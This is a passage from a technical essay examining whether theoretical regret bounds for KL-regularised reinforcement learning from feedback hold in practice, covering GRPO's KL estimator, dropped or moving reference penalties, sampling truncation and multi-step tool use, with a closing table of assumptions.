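Most of these values of η are probably too low, because few recipes keep the reward range at 1. If a correct answer earned 10 points in the OLMo 2 runs, η would be 100 and 143. Dividing 0-or-1 rewards by their standard deviation at least doubles η. In DPO, the reward scale depends on the preference labels. If people prefer one response to another 99 times out of 100, the reward range is at least 4.6, which raises η from 10 to at least 46.

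Even at η = 10, the greedy bound of Wang and colleagues is useless in practice because its factor e^(2η) is about 485 million. With a million candidate functions, δ = 0.05 and constants set to one, the bound on average regret falls below 1 per round only after about 6.6 trillion rounds. Following the reference policy already guarantees regret of at most 1 per round, since rewards lie between 0 and 1. The BT-UCB bound gives an average regret of about 0.03 per round after 100,000 rounds if the eluder dimension is 10.

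### The penalty that GRPO applies

A published KL weight also doesn't guarantee that the training updates lead toward the Gibbs policy. PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss. When the penalty is in the loss, the gradient for each token includes that token's own divergence from the reference, but not its effect on the divergence of later tokens.

In the earlier two-token example, only the response BB earns a reward, and at η = 2 the Gibbs policy starts with B 81% of the time. With the penalty in the loss, exact gradient steps converge to 85% instead, because the gradient for the first B includes the full reward for BB but leaves out the KL of choosing B again.

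The usual estimate of the penalty causes a larger discrepancy. For each sampled token, GRPO computes ρ − log ρ − 1, where ρ is the reference policy's probability for that token divided by the current policy's. The average of this quantity is the reverse KL. But training differentiates it with the sampled tokens held fixed, and the average gradient is then

−E_ref[∇ log π],

which is the gradient of the *forward* KL. A run with this estimator therefore follows a different penalty from the one in the theory, and the logarithmic regret bounds for online learning don't cover it.

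DeepSeek-V3.2 reports a symptom of this. When the current policy gives a token much less probability than the reference policy, the original estimator gives that token a very large weight, which makes training noisy and sometimes unstable. The paper multiplies the estimate by the ratio of the current policy's probability to that of the policy that generated the data. This correction restores the gradient of the reverse KL at each token, although the penalty remains in the loss.

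### Dropped penalties and moving references

In early 2025, Zhao and colleagues described the KL penalty as nearly universal. Many developers of reasoning models have since dropped it. The MiMo team removed it in May 2025 and saw no loss of stability. By December, *Olmo 3* called its removal "a common practice" and reported no over-optimization. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), on a model for science and mathematics problems, reports dropping the penalty because the policy and the reference model together didn't fit in the memory of the team's two GPUs.

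Other teams keep the KL penalty where it helps. The DeepSeek-V3.2 team found that the best strength varies by domain, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. This makes sense if the penalty mainly guards against reward-model errors, because a reliable answer checker leaves the policy fewer errors to exploit.

The KL penalty can still matter without a reward model. In *Where to Look*, the fine-tuned model succeeded on 24.8% of tasks before reinforcement learning. Its success rate fell less when the penalty was stronger, dropping to 15.0% after training with a KL weight of 0.05 and to 9.4% with a weight of 0.01.

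*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that without a KL penalty, the objective no longer refers to the original model. In the theory, η is then infinite, so the greedy guarantees, the 1/ε sample complexity and the logarithmic regret no longer hold. Bounds of order √(dT), such as the second bounds for KL-UCB and BT-UCB, still hold because they apply for any η.

A run without a KL penalty may still end near its starting point because it takes a limited number of small steps. Exact policy-gradient updates accumulate, as they do when the reference resets, so the effective η grows with the length of training. Training longer therefore also changes the target policy.

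Some training methods penalize distance from a reference that changes during training. The GRPO baseline in *Target Policy Optimization* uses the policy that generated the latest batch. Without this penalty, GRPO's error increased during training on tasks with rare rewards. Such a penalty limits each step but not the total distance from the initial model. As with the resets that Huang and colleagues propose, 100 exactly solved rounds at η = 25 would lead to the Gibbs policy for η = 2,500 relative to the initial model. A regret bound for η = 25 would apply to each round's target, but not to the final policy's distance from the initial model.

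Sampling methods can also break the condition that every response keeps some probability. *Top-p sampling* removes the least likely tokens at each step, and the DeepSeek-V3.2 team applies the same restriction when it updates the policy. If each token of a good 500-token response independently had a 1% chance of removal, the response would remain available only 0.7% of the time. Greedy sampling relies on rare responses to correct its mistakes, and truncation can remove those responses.

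### A response as a single action

Treating a complete response to one prompt as a single action loses nothing in principle. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) treats each token as an action, but a response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so both descriptions can give the same total penalty and the same optimum. They differ in computation, because token-level methods can use predictions of how a partial response will end.

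The two descriptions differ once the model uses tools. DeepSeek-V3.2's training included 50,275 search tasks and 24,667 coding tasks, in which web pages and program output arrive between the model's messages. If we treated the whole transcript as one action, the Gibbs policy would also raise the probability of favorable search results, which the model can't do. Conversations have the same problem, since the user's next message depends on the model's last answer.

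Multi-step tasks need a Markov decision process. Zhao and colleagues extend KL-UCB to one with H steps and prove regret of order η·H²·d·log T, ignoring the dependence on the size of the function class. Hong and colleagues add a term of order η·H³·T·ζ² for a function class with approximation error ζ. With 20 steps, η = 10 and ζ = 0.05, that term is 200 per episode, ignoring constants, which exceeds the maximum total reward of 20. Both results assume numerical rewards, so they suit tasks with automatic checkers but don't cover comparisons of whole conversations.

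### Bounds as rankings of algorithms

One defence of proving such bounds, despite their unusable constants and several failed assumptions, is that they are meant for ranking algorithms and predicting trends, not for estimating how many labels developers should buy. A model can predict the direction of an effect correctly even when its numbers are far off. For example, in the small simulations of Wang and colleagues, the bounds correctly predicted that greedy sampling would lose its lead over KL-UCB as the penalty weakened, but they did not predict the η at which this would happen.

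Comparing upper bounds can also mislead, because a bound may depend more on the proof than on the algorithm. When Wang and colleagues reanalyzed greedy sampling with general preferences, they greatly reduced the exponential factor in its bound without changing the algorithm. A ranking based on the earlier bound would have greatly underrated greedy sampling.

Lower bounds and explicit counterexamples are more reliable guides. The two-response example in which greedy sampling gets stuck doesn't depend on any proof technique, and developers can look for the same cause in their own training runs.

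| Assumption | Does training meet it? | Consequence when it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independent prompts from a fixed distribution | Partly: shuffled datasets come close, but filters and conversations change the mix | Greedy bounds grow with the shift; eluder-based bounds for KL-UCB tolerate it |
| One unchanging preference function | Partly: checkers are consistent, but pools of annotators change | The target moves between rounds, and extra labels from the same few people don't remove their bias |
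| Rewards in a known range | Met by most checkers, not by raw reward-model scores | η has no clear meaning, and it varies by prompt under GRPO's usual scaling |
| Realizability | Unlikely to hold exactly, and impossible to verify | The regret bound gains a term of order η·T·ζ² |
| Small eluder dimension | Not met by general neural networks | Optimistic bounds become useless, and optimism itself can explore too much |
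| Strong KL penalty | Rarely: η is usually 10 or more | Greedy bounds become useless; √T bounds remain |
| Fixed reference policy | Partly: some recipes drop it or let it move | Guarantees no longer limit the total distance from the original model |
| Every response keeps some probability | Partly: truncated sampling removes rare tokens | Greedy sampling may never correct an underrated response |
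| A response is a single action | Met for single answers, not for tool use or conversations | The problem needs a Markov decision process, whose bounds grow with the number of steps |
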